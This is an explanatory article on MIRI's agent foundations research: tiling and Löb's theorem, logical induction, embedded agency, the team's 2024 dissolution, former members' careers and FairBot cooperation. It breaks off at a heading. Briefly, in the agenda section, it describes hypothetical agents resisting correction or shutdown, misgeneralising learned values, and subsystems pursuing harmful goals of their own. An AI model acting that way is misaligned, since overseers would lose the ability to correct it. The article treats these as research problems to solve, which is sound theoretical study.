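# How MIRI's agent foundations research connects to alignment theory since 2023

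## What MIRI's agent foundations programme was

Agent foundations is a programme of mathematical research on how an ideal or bounded agent should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the programme from about 2013 until 2024, when the team broke up. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its main subject became AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system that is more capable than any human to pursue goals that are good for humans. The agent foundations researchers mostly proved theorems about idealised reasoners and tried to formalise problems that had no exact statement. They rarely experimented on trained machine-learning systems.

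Several other bodies of theory have developed in alignment research since 2023. Singular learning theory applies a Bayesian theory of statistical models to neural networks. Computational mechanics, which comes from physics, concerns the smallest set of hidden states needed to predict a process. Natural latents are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can infer from any one part. In proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification. How far any of these continues MIRI's programme depends on particular people, problems and results, so the comparison requires knowing what the programme contained. MIRI set out its problems in a 2014 technical agenda, and three works represent its content: Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), *Logical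 Induction* by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), and *Embedded Agency* by Demski and Garrabrant (2019).

### The technical agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that justified confidence in a smarter-than-human system requires both good behaviour in tests and the ability to say exactly what problem the system solves and why it can be expected to solve it. They compared this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player in terms of trees and backtracking. Nobody can build the full game tree, but an engineer who has Shannon's description knows what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of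 foundation for general intelligence before anyone built such systems.

MIRI's researchers chose six topics. Each had to allow immediate progress, lie outside areas where many people already worked, help with aligned systems in particular, and be unsafe to hand over to an AI system. They left out program verification (using proofs to show that software meets its specification) because an active community already studied it, although they thought it was crucial.

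The topic of realistic world-models starts from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction (1964), in which a predictor receives one bit at a time from an environment and weighs every computable environment by its simplicity. The predictor is outside the environment, but a real agent is part of its environment, and it is unclear which environments contain a given algorithm or what "simple" means among them. Goals are also hard to specify. If designers want an agent to produce diamond, they might define diamond by its atomic structure. But if the agent's best model of the world is quantum-mechanical, the goal is undefined until the atoms are identified in that model.

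The programme included decision theory because an agent that computes its choice deterministically takes exactly one action, but must evaluate the actions it will not take in order to choose well. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of oneself. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, although the two programs cannot move differently. Treating both copies as moving together is an easy reply, but it is much harder to define what counts as a copy, which might include the same algorithm in another programming language or a program that makes the same move 98% of the time.

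Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person may know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, but standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows its output. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself. If a designer could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense, so the designer has to reason about it abstractly.

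The other two topics, corrigibility and value learning, allow for human error. An agent is corrigible if it lets its programmers correct it. A toy version is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Penalties for deception do not seem to help, since the agent would still have reason to resist correction in ways that do not technically count as deception. Value learning is the task of learning the operators' goals from data. If the training data labels happy humans "good", the simplest generalisation may be to value human-shaped things that imitate happiness, and the agent might then build large numbers of happy-looking animatronics.

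Soares and Fallenstein admit that decision theory and logical uncertainty can sound like generic AI theory with no special bearing on alignment. They reply that causal reasoning and other crude methods may be good enough to build a powerful system, so ordinary research may never produce the better theory that anyone trying to align the system will need. This is a bet about how AI research would go, and they argue for it mostly by analogy. The generality of the work also matters for later history, because a good general theory of reasoning is useful to people with no interest in MIRI's reasons for wanting one.

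### Tiling and the Löbian obstacle

A year before the agenda came out, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied how an agent could trust its successor. They considered agents that act only on formal proofs, which let them state the problem precisely. An agent "tiles" if it approves building successors that reason as it does, so that its design repeats from one generation to the next like a pattern of tiles. They chose formal logic because people often use formal methods when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and a self-improving agent might need that level of assurance before it rewrites itself.

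The trouble comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and write □P for "P has a proof in T". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

T can prove the implication □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P is true") only for those sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though the implication looks harmless and anyone who relies on T would seem to be committed to it.

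This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □P → P, and add the negation of P to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of P. But if T has no proof of P, then adding the negation of P creates no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding the negation of P makes T inconsistent, T already proves P.

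Suppose an agent with a goal G reasons in T and takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. It is deciding whether to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule.

1. The agent cannot go through the successor's future actions one at a time, because then the successor would be no smarter than its parent. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will lead to G.
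2. From the successor's source code, the agent can prove that the successor takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G. Writing "b → G" for "b leads to G", this gives □(b → G).
3. To trust the action, the agent has to get from □(b → G) to b → G itself. It therefore needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for the actions for which it already proves b → G. The agent is back to checking actions one by one.
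5. The agent cannot simply adopt the missing implication for all sentences as a new rule of T. The rule would also cover the sentence 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1.

The agent would accept any particular proof that its successor showed it, because the two use the same axioms, but it cannot prove in advance that all the successor's proofs are sound. This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent with a stronger theory can prove a weaker theory sound, so it could approve a successor that reasons in the weaker one. But that successor could only approve a successor with a still weaker theory, so each generation would reason in a weaker theory than the last and the original design would not be preserved.

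Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that he and Fallenstein had shown that certain proof-based agents tile if they can prove that their environment has some convenient properties. He extends the argument to environments structured as causal graphs.

A more basic objection is that real agents act on probabilities rather than waiting for proofs, so a difficulty about formal provability may be an artefact of the model. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this and replied that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. However, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though it adds that he offered no positive tiling result on that basis. I think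 these claims are less opposed than they look, since a difficulty can recur in particular probabilistic logics without affecting every agent that reasons probabilistically.

The question itself survives the objection. LessWrong, the web forum where MIRI researchers posted much of their work, has a reference page called *tiling agents* that frames the question as how an agent can trust that the agents it generates will keep goals similar to its own. Formal proof is only one form such trust could take, so later work can take up tiling while ignoring Löb's theorem.

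### Logical induction

A purely proof-based agent assigns no probability to a conjecture until someone proves or disproves it, which makes it a poor model of a mathematician. Probability theory has the opposite fault, which Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed the digit.

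Their solution treats probabilities as prices. For every sentence φ there is a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On each day n the reasoner posts a price for each share, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A "deductive process" gradually releases theorems. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy or sell shares in amounts that depend on the prices. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

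On day n, a trader's holdings have a plausible net worth for each assignment of true and false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days and all such assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks a finite sum and can win without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and the reasoner behind such a market is a logical inductor.

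Suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof comes out on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, all of which it loses in the worst plausible case. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10, so it is $5 ahead. It then gains another 50 cents every day, and by day 100 it is $50 ahead. The trader exploits the market because it never risks more than $4.50 and its gains grow without limit. At a constant price of 90 cents, its gains would still grow without limit, but more slowly. To avoid being exploited by this trader, the market must raise the price towards $1 fast enough that the daily gaps between the price and $1 add up to a finite sum.

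The prices are more than forecasts of what someone will eventually prove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls the construction "Garrabrant induction", explains that the valuation also constrains the prices of sentences that nobody can prove or refute. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader who buys shares in two such sentences, φ and ψ, where "φ or ψ" does have a proof. The trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the holdings are worth at least $10, although neither share will ever pay out on its own.

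Self-referential sentences require one further restriction on traders. One such sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of each trade to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. This lets them find prices at which any given trader makes no trades. They then merge the efficient traders into a single "supertrader", which takes in more of them each day, and set prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. Their main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

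The theorem's guarantees are impressive but lie almost entirely in the long run. Each price converges, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution, with probability 1 for every theorem. Abram Demski had already given an algorithm with limiting coherence in 2012, so the advance is in timing. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, there may be a proof of each single case but none of the general rule. From some finite day onward, a logical inductor still assigns high probability to the nth case by day n, even if running the program on input n would take vastly longer. The theorem supplies no useful bound on when that day arrives, and a logical inductor would remain one even if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense.

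Garrabrant and colleagues describe their logical induction algorithm as ultimately impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about. They list seventeen properties that writers on the subject have wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner and show that the algorithm has twelve, ten of which follow from computability and the no-exploitation criterion. Only one of the other five was impossible from the start: a computable reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit cannot also approach certainty about every general claim as it sees more instances. The algorithm also lacks efficiency and the ability to concentrate on questions that matter for a decision, and they call the remaining two cases unclear. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), still calls logical induction a "partial solution".

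One of the twelve properties is self-trust, meaning that a logical inductor expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Self-trust is relevant to tiling but does not solve it. A logical inductor takes no actions and builds no successors, and trusting one's own later beliefs about arithmetic requires much less than trusting another agent with one's goals.

### Embedded agency

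Demski and Garrabrant call *Embedded Agency* an informal survey, and it has no central theorem. Its contribution is to present MIRI's scattered problems as consequences of one fact, that a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never needs to think about himself. The theory of agents like Alexei is fairly well developed. Its standard model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is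 smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant divide the confusion about agents like Emmy into four parts, but insist that these are aspects of a single problem.

Decision theory is the part about choice, and its main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It searches for proofs about what each action would yield, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. That makes the first half of P true, and the second half is also true, because a conditional with a false "if" clause is always true. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this about itself, so by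 Löb's theorem P does have a proof. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5, having valued the $10 at $0 because it will not take it.

The part on embedded world-models concerns agents too small to hold an accurate picture of their surroundings. A Bayesian starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. An embedded agent such as Emmy cannot store a complete description of any world that includes her, so the true world is not on her list and the usual guarantees about Bayesian learning do not apply.

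Robust delegation covers the relation between an agent and a more intelligent successor. Each has all the power in a different sense, since the initial agent chooses what to build and the successor is much more intelligent. One problem for the successor is to learn and respect the goals of an agent that is easy to manipulate and may describe the world in the wrong terms. The initial agent faces the tiling problem.

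Subsystem alignment is about conflict within one agent. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may create a subsystem that cares only about making money. That subsystem may propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would wreck the world to make more. Such subsystems can also arise by accident, when a search over a large space of possible programs finds one that pursues a goal of its own.

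"Embedded Agency" covers all six topics of the 2014 agenda. Logical uncertainty falls under embedded world-models, and Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility all fall under robust delegation. Only subsystem alignment had no topic of its own in the agenda. Because the work is a survey, it offers later researchers problems and a vocabulary but almost no theorems.

### Four kinds of link

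A newer programme can connect to this body of work in several ways. It has a personnel link if someone whom MIRI employed, funded or published later worked in it, and a problem link if it sets out to answer a question that MIRI's researchers posed. A newer work has a result link if it uses a definition or theorem from MIRI's programme in its own argument, and a citation link if it lists a MIRI work in its references.

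These need not go together. A researcher may change programmes and stop working on the old problem, perhaps because progress had stalled. Someone may learn of a problem in conversation or on a forum and never cite the source. MIRI's work and later work may also draw on the same earlier source. Logical uncertainty was a recognised difficulty by 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it, so someone who works on it today need not have learned of it from MIRI.

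Citations can overstate or understate how closely two pieces of work are connected. Garrabrant and colleagues cite works on fuzzy logic and epistemic logic in a list of neighbouring fields, but that doesn't make logical induction a continuation of fuzzy logic. They also cite Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, whose argument that a rational person's beliefs should not permit a sure loss is the direct model for the no-exploitation criterion. The two cases look the same in a citation count. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* has both a citation link and a result link to MIRI, since it restates the algorithm and builds on it, but a search for "logical induction" could miss it because of the different name.

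A result link is the best evidence of continuity, because the newer argument would be incomplete without the older result. A personnel link shows only that ideas could have passed from the older work to the newer.

### Two senses of the name

MIRI's agent foundations research predates its name. In July 2016, an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced that the agenda would appear in a book under a new title beginning with "Agent foundations". The new title was meant to distinguish it from a second agenda that MIRI would pursue in parallel (Taylor et al., 2016), which has eight research areas and deals with advanced machine-learning systems. In the narrow sense, agent foundations is therefore one of MIRI's programmes and excludes some of MIRI's own alignment research.

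MIRI's agent foundations agenda was never cleanly separate from its machine learning agenda. Jessica Taylor and her co-authors organise the machine learning agenda's eight areas around value specification and error tolerance, both taken from Soares and Fallenstein, and MIRI acknowledged a fair bit of overlap between the two agendas. Taylor also co-wrote the agent foundations paper *Logical Induction* with four others.

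In the wide sense, agent foundations is any mathematical work on what agents, beliefs and goals are, by anyone, that aims to help with alignment. MIRI's own wording encourages this reading. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page for the agenda and its supporting papers, explains the term as developing "the basic conceptual tools and theory" most likely to be useful for engineering beneficial systems. Taken literally, that covers almost every theoretical approach to alignment.

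Under the wide sense, a new theory of abstraction or of learning counts as agent foundations even if its founders had never read a MIRI paper, so continuity is more or less guaranteed by definition. Under the narrow sense, a claim of continuity needs a specific person, problem, theorem or citation linking the theory to MIRI's work, and a search may find none.

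## Where the MIRI researchers went

MIRI's agent foundations team left the institute at the end of June 2024, when several newer theory programmes were already under way. Among the members whose later work is known, most carried on with their own ideas, and none joined a theory programme started by someone else, where they could have introduced MIRI's problems and methods.

### How the team came to leave

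MIRI had moved its main effort away from agent foundations years earlier. In 2017 it began a new line of research that involved much more engineering. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) traces the new directions to separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares himself. One aim was to replace gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of parameters by which neural networks learn, with a kind of optimisation that people could understand and align from the start. Soares thought that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably be unexcited by this work too, since it used software and experiments to address the same sort of confusion. He and Fallenstein had written the 2014 agenda together, and within about three years both were developing something else while still at MIRI.

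In December 2020 Soares concluded that the new research had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. According to MIRI (2024), MIRI first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale while MIRI's leaders looked for better plans. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they turned to policy and communications. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and they thought that without such an effort a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was extremely likely.

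When MIRI explained its new strategy, one staff member added a public dissent from this order of priorities, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The staff member thought MIRI could draw on its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks that would help regulators. This work would have used the theorists' existing skills, but on different questions.

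MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but rapid advances in AI capabilities had made them increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus but decided against it. They also considered and decided against fiscal sponsorship, in which MIRI would have served as the legal and financial home for an independent group with its own restricted funding. MIRI had a similar arrangement with the AI Impacts project.

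The reason MIRI gave was about time. It praised the team's "stellar work", withdrew no theorem, and did not claim that the team had been working on the wrong problems. Praise in a farewell notice is weak evidence, but six months later MIRI wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, which is consistent with the stated reason. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and in December 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

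The decision is still somewhat odd, because a halt to AI progress is most useful if somebody uses the extra time to solve alignment, which looks like a reason to keep theorists on. MIRI's leaders seem to have accepted this in general, since they kept supporting some alignment research. But they apparently had too little hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, even though a successful halt would have removed much of the time pressure they gave as their reason for stopping.

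Demski (2024) described the same event more bluntly that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and after that on applying for grants and jobs. He had not yet secured any funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, so he planned to continue working on tiling. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) links to his post and refers to the "recently discontinued Agent Foundations research program".

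Demski also criticised the secrecy of some of MIRI's research. He accepted that some work, roughly the kind that could make AI more dangerous, should stay private. But people at MIRI had always had an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, and it was never clear to him what. He also had the impression that secret research went significantly slower because it lacked feedback, although some people at MIRI disagreed. The secrecy limits what the newer programmes could have inherited. Work such as *Logical Induction* was available to anyone, but MIRI kept its post-2017 research private by default, and nobody outside can cite or extend an unpublished result. If any of that private research reached the newer programmes, it probably did so through people.

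### Research that stayed at MIRI

Some of this research continued at MIRI after the team ended. In August 2026, MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat* page listed him under "Research" and gave logical uncertainty as his current subject. MIRI's *Benya Fallenstein* page gave her the same title in December 2025, and MIRI still had a staff page for her in April 2026. Both also appear in Longterm Wiki's *Team*, an outside copy of MIRI's staff list from March 2026, where most of their colleagues work on governance or communications. Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another member of the old research staff, do not appear where their names would fall alphabetically.

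A staff page is good evidence that someone holds a post, but poor evidence of what they do in it. Eisenstat's biography is the same as the one in MIRI's *Our Team*, an older roster that still includes people who left in 2024. Fallenstein's no longer mentions her models of logical uncertainty or her work on self-reference in theorem-proving systems, and now has only a general sentence about aligning advanced AI and a line about her degree.

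There is better evidence that Eisenstat is active. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, hopes that researchers may soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that survives a change in an agent's basic concepts. He bases most of that hope on condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts. Gretta Duleba (2026), who managed MIRI's communications team and left the institute early in 2026, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI "never stopped doing technical alignment research", although this is now a much smaller part of what it does. She explains that nobody there wants to halt AI research forever, so a technical solution will eventually be necessary.

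### Eleven careers

The table below covers eleven people who wrote MIRI's main theoretical works or held research positions there. The evidence is uneven. Demski has described his own work in detail, and MATS's *Abram Demski* page lists him as independent. Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* page lists him as a mentor, but the biography there is an old one from MIRI and doesn't show what he researches now. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, was listed under Notadoctor.ai on the website of a 2025 theory conference, which Longterm Wiki has copied. That affiliation alone doesn't establish whether he still works on alignment.

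| Name | Work at MIRI | Latest known work | In a newer theory programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | *Logical Induction*; *Embedded Agency* | Left in 2024 to work independently; no current post found | Not established |
| Abram Demski | *Embedded Agency*; tiling | Independent; tiling and trust between agents | No, continues MIRI's problems |
| Sam Eisenstat | Logical uncertainty; decision theory | Research staff at MIRI; condensation | Yes, one he started |
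| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | *Logical Induction*; decision theory | Foresight Institute mentor; research not checked | Not checked |
| Andrew Critch | *Logical Induction* | Notadoctor.ai in 2025; research not checked | Not checked |
| Jessica Taylor | *Logical Induction*; machine-learning agenda | Not checked | Not checked |
| Benya Fallenstein | 2014 agenda; self-reference | Research staff at MIRI; current projects not established | Not established |
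| Patrick LaVictoire | Machine-learning agenda | Not checked | Not checked |
| Nate Soares | 2014 agenda; *Logical Induction* | President of MIRI; public advocacy | No, left technical research |
| Evan Hubinger | Trained systems that acquire goals of their own | Not checked | Not checked |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate | Learning-theoretic agenda; current post not checked | Yes, one she started |

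"Not checked" means that a person may or may not still be in the field. On this evidence, two of the eleven, Eisenstat and Kosoy, work in a newer theory programme. Two continue the old problems, although for Garrabrant the only evidence is MIRI's 2024 statement that the team would continue independently. Soares left technical alignment research for advocacy about the danger that prompted it, and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The other six have not been placed in any of these groups, including Fallenstein, whose current projects are unknown although the post is known.

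That leaves nobody who moved to work on trained models, but this zero is the least reliable number in the count. Most of the missing information concerns people who left the agent foundations team before 2024 or never belonged to it, and they had more time to move elsewhere. Hubinger is an obvious candidate for this category because his research at MIRI already concerned machine-learned systems. Demski has begun to write about machine-learning ideas, and by January 2026 he had found someone who wanted to try some experiments, but his main subject is still tiling and trust.

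Eisenstat and Kosoy built the newer programmes they work in. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents that cannot settle on a single probability distribution. MIRI's influence on such programmes could be considerable, because their founders already knew MIRI's questions when they chose new ones. No one in the table is known to have moved from MIRI to singular learning theory or computational mechanics, where they would have found definitions and methods already in place.

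Duleba made the clearest recent move from MIRI into a programme that someone else had started. She is not in the table because she was never on the research staff. Before joining MIRI, she managed engineering teams at Google and worked as a relationship counsellor. On 1 January 2026 she began preparing full-time for technical alignment research with John Wentworth, who developed the theory of natural latents. She spent the first part of the year mostly studying. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations give her about a week of material, and she plans to write up the parts of his theory that he has never properly explained in print.

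Duleba used to work at MIRI, but she is learning the theory from Wentworth, and there is no sign that she brought any of MIRI's mathematics to it. Simply counting former employees would give her the same weight as Eisenstat, who worked on logical uncertainty for years before he wrote his own theory of concepts.

### ILIAD

Former MIRI researchers meet people from the newer programmes at ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. Nora Ammann posted the first announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, on 5 June 2024, the same month MIRI announced the team's departure. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann, 2024) invited applications for a free event with more than a hundred participants. The conference was due to open on 28 August at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, about two months after the team left MIRI.

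*Announcing ILIAD* lists agent foundations as a topic alongside singular learning theory, computational mechanics and causal incentives (the use of causal diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence). Garrabrant and Kosoy were among the eleven confirmed speakers. The others included Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who work on singular learning theory; Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who apply computational mechanics to neural networks; James Crutchfield, one of the physicists who created computational mechanics; and Wentworth. MIRI had picked neglected topics for its 2014 agenda, but at ILIAD its programme was one speciality among several, and most of the speakers had come to alignment theory by other routes.

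The organisers held a second conference, ODYSSEY, at the same venue from 25 to 29 August 2025 and let the participants lead the sessions. *Announcing ILIAD2* lists six confirmed attendees: Garrabrant, Murfet, Crutchfield, Hoogland, Shai and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another theory group. Longterm Wiki's copy of the conference website lists fourteen names, including Critch and Wentworth but not Garrabrant. The event was meant for more than a hundred people, so his absence from that list means little.

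Lists like these do not show that the meetings changed anyone's research, for example that a singular learning theorist took up a problem about self-trust after hearing Garrabrant speak. ILIAD's one definite effect on the older work has been to give it a place to appear. Demski published *Understanding Trust* as a paper for the 2024 conference and *Communication & Trust* for the 2025 one. Both continue his work on tiling, and he wrote them after losing the institution that would once have published them.

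### Mentoring

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) advertised a project on tiling at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams work on a research question under a mentor. The team would look for decision theories that an agent would still endorse after thinking about its own design, and try to prove tiling theorems for them. It was to meet from 11 January to 27 April 2025, with each member working ten hours a week. Demski thought that newcomers could treat some smaller goals as ordinary mathematics, but that new tiling theorems would need new ideas and philosophical skill.

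He took on four people: Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. Hsia and Rapoport became his co-authors on *Understanding Trust*, although he had drafted the paper in 2024, before the project began. The weekly meetings continued after the camp ended, and other people can ask to join. He had worked at MIRI on a question that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed in 2013, and he has now taught it to people from outside the old team. This is a stronger connection than a shared speakers' list, but it links MIRI's programme only to its own continuation, not to any of the separate theories.

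Demski recorded most of the meetings to publish them as an explanation of his agenda. He dislikes hearing himself talk and found the videos hard to edit, so only two were online by January 2026. Publishing the recordings fits his 2024 plan to work more openly than he had at MIRI.

In summer 2026 he was also due to mentor at MATS, which pairs junior researchers with established ones. MATS describes his recent work as modelling trust to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI. MATS and similar programmes serve the whole field, and their participants go on to many kinds of work. Joe Collman, who had worked for MATS and researched AI safety via debate, joined MIRI's Technical Governance Team as a researcher in 2024. He came from the same network as Demski's students but went into policy work, which had taken priority over agent foundations at MIRI.

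### Money for independent theorists

Moving from employee to independent researcher could be financially precarious, as it was for Demski. In August 2024 he opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pay a monthly subscription. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he preferred money from people who already valued his work to regularly justifying that work in grant applications. Readers told him to add more expensive tiers, and somebody soon signed up at $500. One reader suggested a $10,000-a-month tier for anyone who wanted to pay a researcher's whole salary, called "Robust Delegation" after the part of *Embedded Agency* about successors.

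When he advertised the AI Safety Camp project later that year, he still had no funding for it. By January 2026, grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and would cover 2026, and he was raising money for 2027 through Manifund, a website where donors can fund individual projects. He does not name the main donors.

Supporters of the old team had hoped to bring its members together in one organization. They set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied on behalf of several former members to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's survival. According to one person involved, AFFINE received relatively little, and its members would probably keep applying separately. In 2025 the same fund offered MIRI $1.6 million if other donors matched it, for a budget that went mainly to communications and governance. Duleba also applied to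 the fund, for her work with Wentworth. Independent theorists may therefore be seeking money from a fund that also pays for the public campaign MIRI now puts first.

Governments have become another possible source of funding. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with more than £15 million. It later announced 60 grants and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. UK AISI names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the backers. The total is several times what MIRI spent in any year from 2019 to 2023, but it covers alignment research of every kind. None of the eleven people in the table is known to have received a grant from it.

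## Work that continues MIRI's problems directly

Few former MIRI researchers are known to have joined newer programmes, but other people have worked on problems from MIRI's programme since 2023. They have studied how programs that read each other's code can cooperate, how to assign probabilities to sentences that nobody can prove or refute, and how to describe an agent that is part of its environment. The work on cooperation has the most definite results, and it relies more on MIRI's theorems than on its former staff.

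### FairBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. A player gains a point by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

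In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. Two programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. One simple program, which Levine (2026) calls CliqueBot in *Math for AI Safety*, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and a player who switches to another program gains nothing because CliqueBot then defects. But if somebody adds a comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other.

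However its opponent's code is written, FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. In 2014, Mihály Barász and five co-authors proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. Levine gives an argument for this that is short if Löb's theorem is assumed. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and write □P for "P has a proof", as before.

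1. If P has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs about the other and cooperates, so P is true.
2. Peano arithmetic can establish this from the source code of the two programs, so it proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves P.
4. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

In the tiling problem, Löb's theorem is an obstacle because an agent cannot prove □P → P for everything its successor might conclude. FairBot's code makes that implication easy to prove for one sentence, since a proof of cooperation causes FairBot to cooperate. Löb's theorem then guarantees that a proof of cooperation exists.

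FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about the two programs. To do so, it would have to find a proof of the false statement that the other program cooperates with it.

Four of the six authors, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, had close ties to MIRI. FairBot is therefore part of MIRI's programme even when the programme is defined narrowly, and newer work that uses the theorem is linked to MIRI through that result.

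### Proofs of limited length

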